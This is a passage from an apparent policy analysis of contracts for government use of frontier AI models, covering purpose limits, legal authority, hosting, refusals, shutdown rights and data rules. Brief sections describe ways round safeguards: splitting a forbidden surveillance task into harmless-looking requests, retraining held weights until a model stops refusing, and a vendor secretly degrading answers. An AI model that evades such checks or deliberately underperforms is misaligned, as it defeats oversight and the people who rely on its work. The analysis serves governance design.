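Under this text, the second request would clearly be refused, and the manager's argument fails because residents' phones are not the utility's system. But the definition also prevents the agency from directly warning a hospital affected by the same flaw. The agency must wait for the software maker to do it. A drafter might add other operators of the same software to the permitted recipients, which would help the hospital without helping the offensive unit.

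A closed list of purposes also excludes harmless uses, such as ranking bidders for a furniture contract. The agency may have a good reason to want this help, and the vendor may not object. To allow it, the agreement needs to list another purpose, with the safeguards that procurement law requires.

### When the purpose changes

GSA's drafts differ on who can change the terms. The March draft let the parties revise the licence for a particular order by agreement, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have narrowed "any lawful Government purpose" order by order. Pullin and colleagues found no equivalent in the June draft, which required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

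A contracting officer is poorly placed to make this decision alone, because she controls the terms and the money but may know little about surveillance law or breaking into networks. A sounder clause would require three people on the government's side to sign: the official who answers for the programme, a lawyer who identifies the statute that authorises the new task, and the contracting officer, who makes the change binding. The parties would negotiate the vendor's role, which might include a veto over risky purposes and notice of the others. As Tillipman points out, the government can direct changes to many ordinary federal contracts on its own, so a vendor that wants a veto must get it written into the agreement.

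Fresh review should also follow some changes that leave the stated purpose alone. The utility's engineers might begin by sending the cyber agency copies of their code and end by giving its AI agent a password to repair the live pumps. Both count as cyber defence, but a mistake in the second case could cut off a city's water. Good triggers are events that nobody has to argue about:

- the agency adds a new kind of personal data;
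- a new office or outside body starts to receive the results;
- the model starts to make a decision or take an action that a person used to handle;
- the vendor replaces the model;
- a law or policy that the clause cites changes.

Replacement models will trigger frequent reviews. In his January memo, Hegseth ordered his AI office to arrange for the department to get new models within 30 days of their public release. A full legal review each time would be impractical, so for a routine upgrade the agency could rerun a fixed set of tests for each approved purpose and look further only if the results change.

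GSA's June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before a planned replacement of the model and to report any change that weakened safeguards within seven days of identifying it, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The March text does not similarly require an agency to tell the vendor that it has started using the model for something else. Without that requirement, a vendor with a veto over new purposes may never learn of them.

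The agreement must also deal with material the agency already holds when a purpose changes or ends. GSA's drafts require the contractor, when the contract ends, to securely delete government data from all its systems and certify the deletion in writing, unless the government directs otherwise. The agency can export its material first.

The government owns everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out, and there is hardly any limit on how it may use them. The June definition of outputs, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quotes, includes analyses, logs and anonymised data, even where the answer draws on the contractor's own reference material. The association complained that this could hand its members' property to the government, and GSA excluded that underlying material in the final clause. But suppliers' complaints about ownership don't address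 how the results are used later. The June licence limits the purposes for which an agency may use the model, but not what the agency may do with an answer it owns. The cyber agency could scan the utility's software within the scope of its order, close the order, and give the offensive unit the list a year later.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a body that collects personal data for one stated purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one, whoever owns the file. The regulation does not cover national security work, and it would not protect a list of software flaws, which is not personal data. A contract can apply the same idea to all of the model's outputs. The agency would label each stored output with the purpose it was produced for, and anyone who wanted to use it for another purpose would need the same approval as for a new request to the model.

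Results from a forbidden use need different treatment. If the manager had run the location data anyway, deleting the summary immediately would protect the residents but also destroy the evidence. The agency should block staff access to the summary, keep it for investigators, and delete it when they finish. Until then, nobody should act on it.

### Whether closed lists are too slow

Military officials have a serious objection to listing permitted purposes in advance. Missions change quickly, and nobody writing a contract in March can list everything a commander will need in September. In his memo, Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Suppose the list covers the defence of federal networks, and attackers shut down the cranes at a privately owned port. The specialists who could help have a model that can find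 the fault, but their contract doesn't cover using it there.

An access agreement can partly solve this by stating purposes at a sensible level of generality. "Defence of any network whose operator has asked for help" would have included the port. The agreement also needs a fast way to add purposes, and Hegseth's memo shows that a department can set deadlines for such decisions. He gave officials who refuse a request for data seven days to justify the refusal, and he set up a monthly board that can waive internal rules. An access agreement could likewise require an answer to a proposed purpose within seven days. In an emergency, one named duty officer could approve it immediately for 72 hours, with the full review to follow.

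Tiers reduce the number of requests that need approval. The lowest tier could be open to any lawful use that affects no outside person's rights or property, such as translating a manual or tidying code. The middle tier would cover listed purposes, such as checking invoices for fraud, and the agency could add to the list by notifying the vendor. The top tier would cover tasks that could deprive someone of life, liberty or livelihood, or that involve entering someone else's computer system. Both sides would have to sign off on each of these purposes, in advance wherever possible. Under this scheme, the port's operator could get help on Sunday night, while the offensive unit would have to wait for approval.

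A list of purposes for the top tier may reveal a secret plan. The parties can put those entries in a classified annex, but the vendor then needs staff who are cleared to read it and on duty when a request arrives, and a small company may have no cleared staff.

Tiers also create disputes over classification, since officials in a hurry will describe a risky task as a harmless one. Summarising a spreadsheet sounds like office work, even if the spreadsheet records the movements of 50,000 residents. The tier should therefore depend on the data and on what happens to the people in it, far more than on the verb in the request. Emergency approvals need a similar safeguard, such as a rule that nobody may renew one without the full review. Otherwise, officials could keep renewing a 72-hour exception indefinitely without anyone examining its purpose.

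The objection that a closed list slows the agency down is mostly right for office software with no access to sensitive records, where the delay would outweigh the protection. The objection is much weaker for intrusion, surveillance and targeting, because a mistake there may be impossible to undo even if it was lawful, and the agency already expects its staff to seek approval before acting.

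## Legal basis, and what a contract cannot change in public law

A purpose clause defines what an agency may do with a vendor's product, but it gives the agency no power over people. That power comes from public law, meaning the constitutions, statutes, administrative law and human rights law that empower and limit government bodies. OpenAI can license a model to a police force, but it can't authorise an officer to search a house, and the licence is no defence for an officer who searches one illegally.

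Contracts and public law also give rights to different people. Usually only the agency and the vendor can enforce an access agreement. If a model misreads a man's file and the agency stops his pension, he generally can't sue over a breach of the vendor's terms. He may be able to appeal under the pension statute, and the agreement can't remove any right he has to do so.

### Four combinations of contract and law

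A reviewer has to check separately whether the contract permits a task and whether the law authorises it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The law authorises the task | The law does not authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract permits it | A tax agency uses the model to check the arithmetic on tax returns | A federal museum uses the model to pick out rich donors from tax returns that a contact at the tax agency passed on |
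| The contract forbids it | The Pentagon uses the model in a fully autonomous weapon that has passed its own reviews | An agency uses the model to track journalists in order to punish them for their articles |

The museum's contract allows data analysis, so the vendor may have no complaint. But federal law keeps tax returns confidential except for purposes that Congress has listed, and fundraising isn't one of them. Similarly, in Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, though nobody disputed its right as a customer to use the software.

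If a contract bans the use of a model in autonomous weapons, the vendor has a complaint when the ban is broken, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, OpenAI's contract would permit surveillance or weapons uses that fall within existing law and Pentagon policy, and Anthropic's would not. An officer who respected Anthropic's ban could still lawfully do the same job with another company's model.

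An "any lawful use" clause removes two of the four combinations on paper, because the contract then permits exactly what the law permits. The museum would breach its contract as well as the tax code. The vendor gains little from this in practice because, as Tillipman points out, a dispute over the government's reading of the law would end months or years after the use.

### What the legal-basis field should cite

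A useful entry cites the statute that empowers the agency, the main limits on that power, and the official who certified that the task falls within both. For a model that helps a tax agency choose which returns to examine, it might read:

- Task: suggest which small-business tax returns an examiner should review.
- Power: section 7602 of the US tax code, which lets the agency examine records to check whether a return is correct.
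- Limits: section 6103 (who may see tax returns, and for what); section 7605(b) (no unnecessary examinations); section 6751(b) (a supervisor must approve most penalties in writing).
- Certified by: a named lawyer, on a stated date, for this task only.

With this entry, a reviewer can raise specific problems. Section 6751(b), for example, exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means" from the supervisor's approval. If the agency later let the model propose penalties, someone would have to decide whether the exemption covered those penalties. Congress wrote the exemption in 1998, long before a model could assess a taxpayer's excuses, and probably had simple arithmetic in mind.

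Every lawful task complies with "applicable law", so an entry that cites only that phrase doesn't help a reviewer distinguish one task from another or find out whether any statute supports the task in question. The phrase also adds little as a contract term. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, go through OpenAI's published terms phrase by phrase and conclude that "consistent with applicable law" merely repeats the permission for "all lawful purposes".

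An individual official should sign the certificate, because a department can't explain its reasoning to an auditor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that each consequential decision at an AI laboratory should have an identifiable owner, "not a committee, function, or title", whom others can question afterwards. A certificate doesn't make a task lawful, and a lawyer under pressure may sign one that is wrong. But if a court or an inspector finds the mistake, they will know who made it and what that person had read.

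### Who can change each source

The limits in such an entry may come from several kinds of law, some much easier to change than others. The table ranks the American sources by legal authority, highest first.

| Source | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states; courts can change how officials must read it | The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791 |
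| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto | The tax code's confidentiality rule |
| Presidential order or memorandum | The president alone | NSM-25, which lasted 19 months |
| Agency directive | The department's leaders | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| Contract | Both parties; in many ordinary federal contracts, the government can also direct changes alone | OpenAI's surveillance terms, reworded within three days of signing |

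A contract ranks last because it can't override any of the others. But a negotiated contract may be harder for the government to change than a directive, since the vendor has to agree. The Pentagon issued its autonomous weapons directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, and Trump has since ordered another version, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. None of these steps required a vendor's consent. If the parties copy a limit from a policy into their contract, the limit can therefore remain in force after the government changes the policy.

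A reviewer should note which level each limit comes from. The agency's leaders can't allow a practice that a statute forbids, but they can quickly lift a ban that exists only in a directive. The vendor may want the contract to repeat that kind of ban.

### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 ranks in the middle of the table. Trump addressed it to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. The White House text sets out a policy with four pillars:

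- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. They may customise a system or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. This pillar includes the no-disable requirement.
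- Accountability: agencies may not develop or use AI to suppress speech or to build in an ideological slant. This pillar also includes the ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

The accountability pillar also makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for meeting these obligations "at every level of command". An officer can't blame the software or its supplier. However, the rule sets no penalty, requires no record and assigns no outside body to check compliance. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so someone an agency tracked unlawfully would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

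The surveillance ban does not specify whom it protects, but the sentences after it refer to the privacy of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to this wording in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. A presidential memorandum can't take those protections away, but it could mislead an analyst who treats it as a full statement of the rules.

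Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. CFR describes the targets as companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum is less direct. It doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", and its no-disable requirement covers only interference "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If officials sign a contract that limits use, they know of the limit and have approved it, so the memorandum seems to leave room for negotiated limits.

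The memorandum that Trump revoked was more specific about what agencies could not do. President Biden issued NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), in October 2024 with a companion framework of working rules. The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also banned removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

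Other uses counted as "high-impact", such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty or job. Before using AI for these, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting and train its operators. It also had to list the use in a yearly inventory. Under the White House framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these safeguards for up to a year at a time. The officer had to decide on each waiver personally, justify it in writing and report it to the head of the department within three days.

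Under Trump's NSPM-11, officials need a one-year exception to keep using a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy. Biden's framework instead required a waiver to skip a safeguard.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who analysed NSPM-11 for CFR, sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums, because both hold human commanders responsible. EPIC stresses that NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the framework's lists and procedures. Horowitz is right about the principle, but an access agreement depends more on the detail that EPIC describes. A contract that limited a model to uses "consistent with NSM-25 and associated guidance" would have referred to rules no longer in force after 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded both. He left the replacement rules to a later policy, which is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies only "to the extent appropriate".

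Some of the framework's bans repeated higher law, such as the First Amendment, which still protects people from punishment for their speech. But the ban on using AI to infer people's emotions rested largely on the framework, so a single signature removed it.

### Whether a contract can fix the law in place

OpenAI claims to be protected against this kind of change because its agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". When a member of the public asked which words did this, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, pointed to the published contract language. She said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

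Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published words don't have that effect. Courts normally judge whether an act is lawful by the law in force at the time. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle their injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour the deal.

The closest precedent Howard and Versweyveld cite is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During a banking crisis, federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress later abolished the treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld read the Court's decision as confirming that this phrase covers later laws. They add that lawyers who want a contract to be governed by the law as it stood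 at signing use an explicit "freezing clause", found mostly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause.

This argument is persuasive about what OpenAI's published words mean. It is weaker as an argument that no contract could do what OpenAI wants, because in both cases Congress had made the law stricter or withdrawn a benefit, whereas OpenAI worries that the rules will get looser. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some weapon, it could still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's model in that weapon without breaking any law. The promise would not stop Congress from legislating either. It would be an ordinary limit on how a product is used, much like a software licence that forbids copying.

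*Winstar* also helps the vendor in one respect, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise to the savings banks even though the new law applied to them. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would bind the government, since it is not liable for the effects of its "public and general" acts on its own contracts. That defence fits a statute that applies to everyone, but it is weaker if a department rewrites its own directive to escape a supplier's terms.

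The department's own policies are the more pressing problem, because it can change them without Congress. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* makes this distinction and finds OpenAI's claim to be protected against policy changes dubious on the public evidence. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, for example, depends partly on department policy, so the party that it is supposed to bind can partly rewrite it. A firmer clause would turn the old policy into a term of the contract:

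> The Department shall not use the model in any way that the policy in Annex A forbids, even if the Department later amends or withdraws that policy. Where a later law or policy is stricter, the Department shall follow the stricter rule.

The second sentence matters because a newer policy may protect people better than the old one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the limits in a contract tied only to the 2023 directive might not cover some of this software.

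Even the firmer clause has weaknesses. An annex can preserve the text of a policy but not how government lawyers read it. Tillipman warns that the two sides' current agreement on what the Fourth Amendment requires will last only until the government's interpretation changes. The clause would also be hard to enforce, because a vendor in a contract dispute with the government can usually recover money at most, and OpenAI would struggle to show a financial loss from the Pentagon's use of its model in a weapon. The clause would also end with the contract and would never apply to another company's model.

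### Who should set limits beyond existing law

The law allows some uses that many people would want to stop, such as feeding years of bought location data to a model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's analysis that NSPM-11 leaves open who has the authority to limit such uses.

The administration answers that elected leaders should decide and that a private firm should have no veto. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 lists clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, who also hasn't seen the intelligence behind a military decision. If one vendor had a veto, every vendor would, including one whose owner had investments in a hostile country or disliked an ally that the United States had promised to defend. If each company set its own limits, a soldier's options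 would depend on which model her unit had bought.

In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI purchases during a war. In September they ruled that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority. But the case was about which suppliers the Pentagon may exclude, and it didn't settle what the Pentagon may do with a model.

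The word "veto" also overstates what most vendors ask for. A company that won't sell its model for one purpose leaves the government free to buy another or build its own. The objection is much stronger when a company can cut off a model during an operation, or when no rival product is good enough. Leaving the decision to "elected government" means, in practice, leaving it to executive-branch officials and lawyers, who often work in secret. Horowitz supports making commanders accountable but warns that this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks and balances.

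Vendors can reply that legislators never chose to allow these uses. When following a person took a team of officers, the effort required protected most people, and nobody needed a law against following everyone. A model makes such surveillance easy before any parliament has debated it. The website techyes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to conduct surveillance on a massive scale. A vendor also knows more than its customers about how its model fails. According to Built In, Anthropic argues that autonomous weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. And a vendor that runs the safety stack can block a forbidden use as it happens, which Tillipman thinks may achieve what contract terms cannot.

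Competition undermines the protection that a vendor's limits provide. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". If he is right, one company's refusal only moves the work to another. A vendor can also change its limits whenever its leaders or investors change their minds, and the people those limits protect have no say.

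Tillipman and Nguyen both want Congress to legislate on these questions. A statute binds every agency and covers every model, including those the government builds for itself. Legislators have to debate it in public, whereas OpenAI's full agreement with the Pentagon is still unpublished, so citizens can't check what it protects them from. A statute can also let an injured person sue, which a contract between two other parties rarely does. Nguyen suggests writing the main elements of NSPM-11, including the revised weapons rules and the surveillance ban, into the coming defence and intelligence bills.

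Congress works slowly, though, and most of its members know little about classified uses. Nguyen's proposal also has a gap, because a statute that banned "unlawful" surveillance would add nothing unless Congress defined which surveillance was unlawful. Congress would have to decide, for instance, whether an agency needs a warrant before using a model to combine purchased records into a profile of one person.

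Congress still has the best claim to set rules on surveillance and the use of force, because both affect people whom neither the agency nor the vendor represents. Until Congress acts, vendors have good reason to negotiate limits on their own products, and officials can reasonably insist that they do so before signing, while the agency still has time to choose another supplier.

### National security in European law

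European legislators have written general rules for AI but mostly left national security out of them. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, regardless of who operates them, so the exemption can cover a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army.

The word "exclusively" is an important limit for general-purpose models. If an intelligence service lends its system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to the police work. A company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals still has duties under the Act for the hospital sales. An access agreement in an EU country should therefore separate national security tasks from policing and administration, even when the same ministry does all three.

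The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

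Neither exclusion frees an intelligence service from the older European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all the Council's members, including Britain. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had to authorise it. So a British or French intelligence service that searches intercepted messages with a frontier model still needs a national statute that meets the court's standards to cite in the legal-basis field.

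## Technical terms: model version, safeguards, hosting and data

Two offices can use the same model for the same lawful purpose and still run very different risks. Suppose both use it to check invoices for fraud. In one office, clerks paste invoices into a chat window and the model lists anything odd. In the other, the model runs as an agent with a login to the payments system and can freeze a supplier's account overnight. The same purpose clause and statute cover both uses, but a mistake in the second office could leave a small firm unable to pay its staff before anyone arrives at work to correct it.

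What a model can do depends on its version, the safeguards around it, the computers it runs on, and the tools and data it can reach. The technical terms covering these also determine whether anyone can enforce the purpose clause. For example, a vendor that has banned surveillance but can't see any requests has to trust its customer to comply.

### Where the model runs

The table gives the usual position for four forms of hosting. A contract can change most of the entries.

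| Hosting | Who can see the use | Who can update the filters | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own cloud | The agency, and the vendor as far as the contract allows | The vendor, at any time | The vendor, almost at once |
| Government cloud run by a cloud company | The agency and the cloud company; the vendor only if the contract gives it access | The vendor or the cloud company, often after a security review | The cloud company or the agency |
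| Isolated classified network | The agency and any cleared vendor staff | Cleared staff, who bring updates in from outside | The agency, and the vendor if its staff run the system |
| Device in the field | The unit that holds the device | Whoever controls the device | The unit that holds the device |

A vendor with enough access to block forbidden requests can also cut off lawful ones. A government can secure its supply by moving the model onto its own machines, but the vendor then loses its means of enforcing limits.

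When a model runs on a field device, the government holds its weights, the numbers that training produced. The government's engineers could remove the filters or retrain the model until it stopped refusing, and the vendor might never find out. An enemy who captured the device could do the same. An agency gets similar control by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, on its own servers. NSPM-11 allows this because its adaptation pillar covers open-source products.

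A vendor can also help run a cloud inside a classified network, which is how OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain requests and answers. The company says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

A classifier can catch a blatantly prohibited request, such as one to pick targets for a drone swarm with no human involved, but the facts that make a request lawful are often missing from its text. If an analyst pastes in 300 names and asks for a summary of their travel, the request looks the same whether the names came from a foreign intelligence file or a list of protesters in Denver. An analyst could also split a prohibited task into twenty requests that each look harmless.

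OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. That is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but much less of one for an air-defence gun wired to a network, which could send images to a data centre and receive a target in reply. To exclude that gun, an agreement has to ban connecting weapons to the model over a network, as well as running the model on field devices.

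The company claims "full discretion" over its safety stack in its own summary, but the contract language in the same post requires only that use be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It doesn't specify whose protocols, so the Pentagon could argue that its own apply.

### The ban on vendor refusals

In its March 2026 draft, GSA tried to take this discretion away from vendors. Under the draft, a vendor's system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights.

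The second sentence matters because some of a model's refusals come from training and are part of the weights, while others come from filters and from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's text. The law firm Baker Botts reads the ban as aimed at system prompts, filters and use restrictions. On that reading, a vendor would have had to switch off its filters but would have kept any limits it had trained into the model. That would give vendors a reason to put more limits into the weights, where it is harder to make an exception for an agency with a good case.

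Officials reasonably complained that vendors design their filters for the public, and that some government work resembles what those filters are supposed to stop. For example, a customs officer needs to know how smugglers hide fentanyl, and an army doctor may ask how much nerve agent a casualty can survive.

Vendors also have good reasons to keep safeguards. OpenAI objects that some rivals reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which can't stop a request in progress. Filters also protect the agency, for instance when someone uses an employee's stolen password. Some refusals exist because the model is bad at the task. Baker Botts points out that the draft also required truthful answers, so removing these refusals could violate that requirement.

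GSA dropped the ban in June. Pullin and colleagues note that the June licence covers only the commercially available features needed for the work, which suggests that agencies will mostly get the product with its ordinary safeguards. But GSA's final clause overrides conflicting vendor policies, so it may cancel a policy that forbids a task while the filter that enforces the policy still blocks the task. The agency and the vendor should settle this in the order.

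### Policy refusals, reliability refusals and shutdowns

A policy refusal blocks work that the model could do well. A vendor might, for example, forbid its model to compile a journalist's contacts. The agency may disagree with the rule, but can plan around it if told before signing. The agreement should therefore list the blocked categories of work in an annex.

A reliability refusal blocks work that the model does badly. For example, a model might decline an intelligence officer's request to identify a man from a blurred drone image because such identifications are often wrong. Forcing it to answer would produce only a guess. The agreement should require the vendor to disclose its test results for such tasks. An official could then override the refusal for low-stakes work, with the error rate shown on the screen, but not where a wrong answer could get someone killed.

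A remote shutdown stops every task at once, including those nobody disputes. If the model refuses a request, an officer can give the job to a person, but a headquarters that loses the model altogether may lose its translations and supply schedules halfway through an operation.

The user may be unable to tell a policy refusal from a reliability refusal, since both can appear as the same polite apology. A bare count of refusals has the same problem. The disputed OpenAI draft that called for "minimal refusal rates" would have rewarded a model for guessing at the man in the drone image. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to document cases in which commercial models decline government-relevant queries. Such a record would be more useful if each entry gave the reason:

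> The vendor may block a request only if it falls into a category listed in Annex B or is for a task that the model has failed in testing. Whenever the system blocks a request, it shall display which of these reasons applies. The vendor shall not make the model give deliberately weaker answers instead.

The last sentence covers a vendor secretly making its model worse at a task the vendor dislikes, which would be harder to detect than openly blocking the task.

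### The no-disable requirement

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 is aimed mainly at shutdowns, but its wording covers much more. It requires agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the test is capability, a vendor that could cut off a customer fails it even if it has never done so. The memorandum doesn't define "depend on", so it is unclear whether the requirement covers an office chatbot.

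The punctuation also leaves unclear whether government approval excuses a shutdown or only a modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies "without prior approval" to all three acts. It also omits the word "materially", so read literally, it would require approval for even the smallest change to a filter.

CFR describes the requirement as a ban on "kill switches" and as a way for a government that can't outbuild the leading companies to gain leverage over them through contracts. Commanders have good reason to want it, because a company could cut off a model over a billing dispute or under pressure from a foreign government, and soldiers might be harmed as a result.

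But almost any vendor that runs a model in its own cloud has the forbidden capability. For example, OpenAI has the right to update its classifiers, and a new classifier that blocks some requests prevents some use. OpenAI's account of the agreement, published three months before the memorandum, doesn't explain how full discretion could coexist with government approval. Safety is also an argument for leaving the vendor some power to act alone, because if attackers had taken control of a model, waiting two days for an official's signature could do more damage than switching it off.

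The parties can reconcile most of this by approving some changes in advance:

- The vendor fixes security flaws immediately and informs the agency the same day.
- The agency tests any new filter on a mission system, and has five working days to approve or reject it.
- Before ending service, the vendor gives 90 days' notice, and the agency keeps a frozen copy of the model on servers that the government controls.

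The frozen copy protects an operation from a sudden cut-off. But for three months the vendor cannot stop a forbidden use, and the copy will miss security fixes. Restricting the copy to tasks already running on the day of the notice would reduce both risks. A vendor will also want assurance that the government will delete the copy, and some vendors may refuse to hand over their weights.

### Model versions and notice of changes

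An agency that tested one model in March may be using another by June. Anthropic gave developers a typical warning on 30 September 2026, when it announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) counts this as 61 days' notice and argues that notice is of little use unless the customer can also try the replacement on its own work while the old model is still running.

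GSA's March draft covers this and several related problems. The table shows the draft's main terms and what is publicly known about the later versions. Pullin and colleagues are the source for the June version, and Zava is the main source for the final clause.

| Term | March 2026 draft | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor model before the old one goes | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | The final clause has the same periods |
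| Notice of a change that weakens safeguards or accuracy | Within 7 days of identifying it | June kept this, with flexibility in emergencies; the final clause also has 7 days |
| Notice of a planned change of model or service provider | 30 days before | June kept this |
| Training models on government data | Forbidden | June kept the ban |
| Human access to government data | "Eyes off", with narrow exceptions | June kept limits on access |
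| Data at the end of the contract | Delete and certify in writing | June kept deletion; the final clause names fine-tuned weights and caches |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | June dropped the ban |

These periods give the government less protection than they appear to. The contractor need only make a "reasonable effort" to provide the successor model. The seven days start only when the contractor identifies a harmful change, so a benefits office could rely on a less accurate model for weeks before then. An integrator that depends on another company's model need only pass on a retirement notice within five business days of receiving it and make its best efforts to provide the replacement, according to Zava.

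The periods also fit badly with the Pentagon's timetable, although GSA's clause governs only contracts that GSA administers. A 30-day evaluation starting on release day would use up all the time Hegseth allows for making a new model available. An agency can evaluate a model faster by preparing its tests in advance. A tax office, for example, could keep 500 old returns with known answers, run the current model and its successor on them, and reject the successor if it makes more mistakes on any type of return.

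Those tests should run on the system that staff actually use. The same version can behave differently behind a new filter or system prompt, so the agreement should record the filter, the system prompt and the model's exact version number. GSA's final clause helps by letting the government run automated tests on the system as its users have it. But the permitted subjects include "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose models give answers they dislike. An agency could avoid that suspicion by publishing what it counts as a failure.

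### Government data and the detection of misuse

The ban on training helps keep government documents out of a model's answers to other users. If a vendor trained a public model on a ministry's draft budget, the model might later reproduce parts of it for a bank. GSA's March draft also forbids vendors from using government data for marketing or business decisions, and requires them to keep it separate from other customers' data and within the agreed premises or services.

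Under the "eyes-off" rule, the vendor's staff may read government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. The vendor must log and justify each reading, and the government must be able to see the log.

The final clause also protects information about how the government uses a model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that "government usage context" includes records that together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities or priorities. Request counts that reveal nothing individually may support such an inference when compared. For example, if a naval office that usually sends 40 requests a night about Baltic ports sends 4,000 one night, anyone who sees the totals might guess that an operation is coming.

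Unusual totals are also one sign companies look for when they search for misuse. The training ban creates another difficulty because it covers all machine-learning models, including safety classifiers. Read literally, it would prevent a vendor from using an agency's forbidden requests to train its filter to recognise later ones.

A vendor could use the exception for incidents to argue that its staff may read a request that appears to break the agreement. For its reporting rule, GSA's draft uses a federal definition of "incident" that includes violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, and the vendor could claim that the same definition applies to the exception. The agency could reply that GSA's clause overrides the vendor's policies, so the agreement should state whether staff may read such requests. This term is most needed in contracts with integrators. Baker Botts describes a small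 contractor that depends on a developer's non-negotiable click-through terms, and such a firm can't promise much about what the developer's staff will read.

One solution is to let cleared vendor staff, who understand the model, review suspicious requests inside the government's network, so the data stays there. OpenAI plans to have cleared safety researchers "in the loop", though it doesn't specify in its post whether they will read individual requests. But a cleared researcher who finds an illegal operation generally can't describe it to an employer who lacks clearance, so the people who could end the contract may never learn of the breach. The agreement should therefore name a lawful way for her to report it to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.

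Alternatively, the government could run the monitoring itself. This protects secrets best, but monitors who report to the manager whose staff they are watching have little reason to find problems. An inspector general's office would be more independent, though it may lack people who understand the classifiers.

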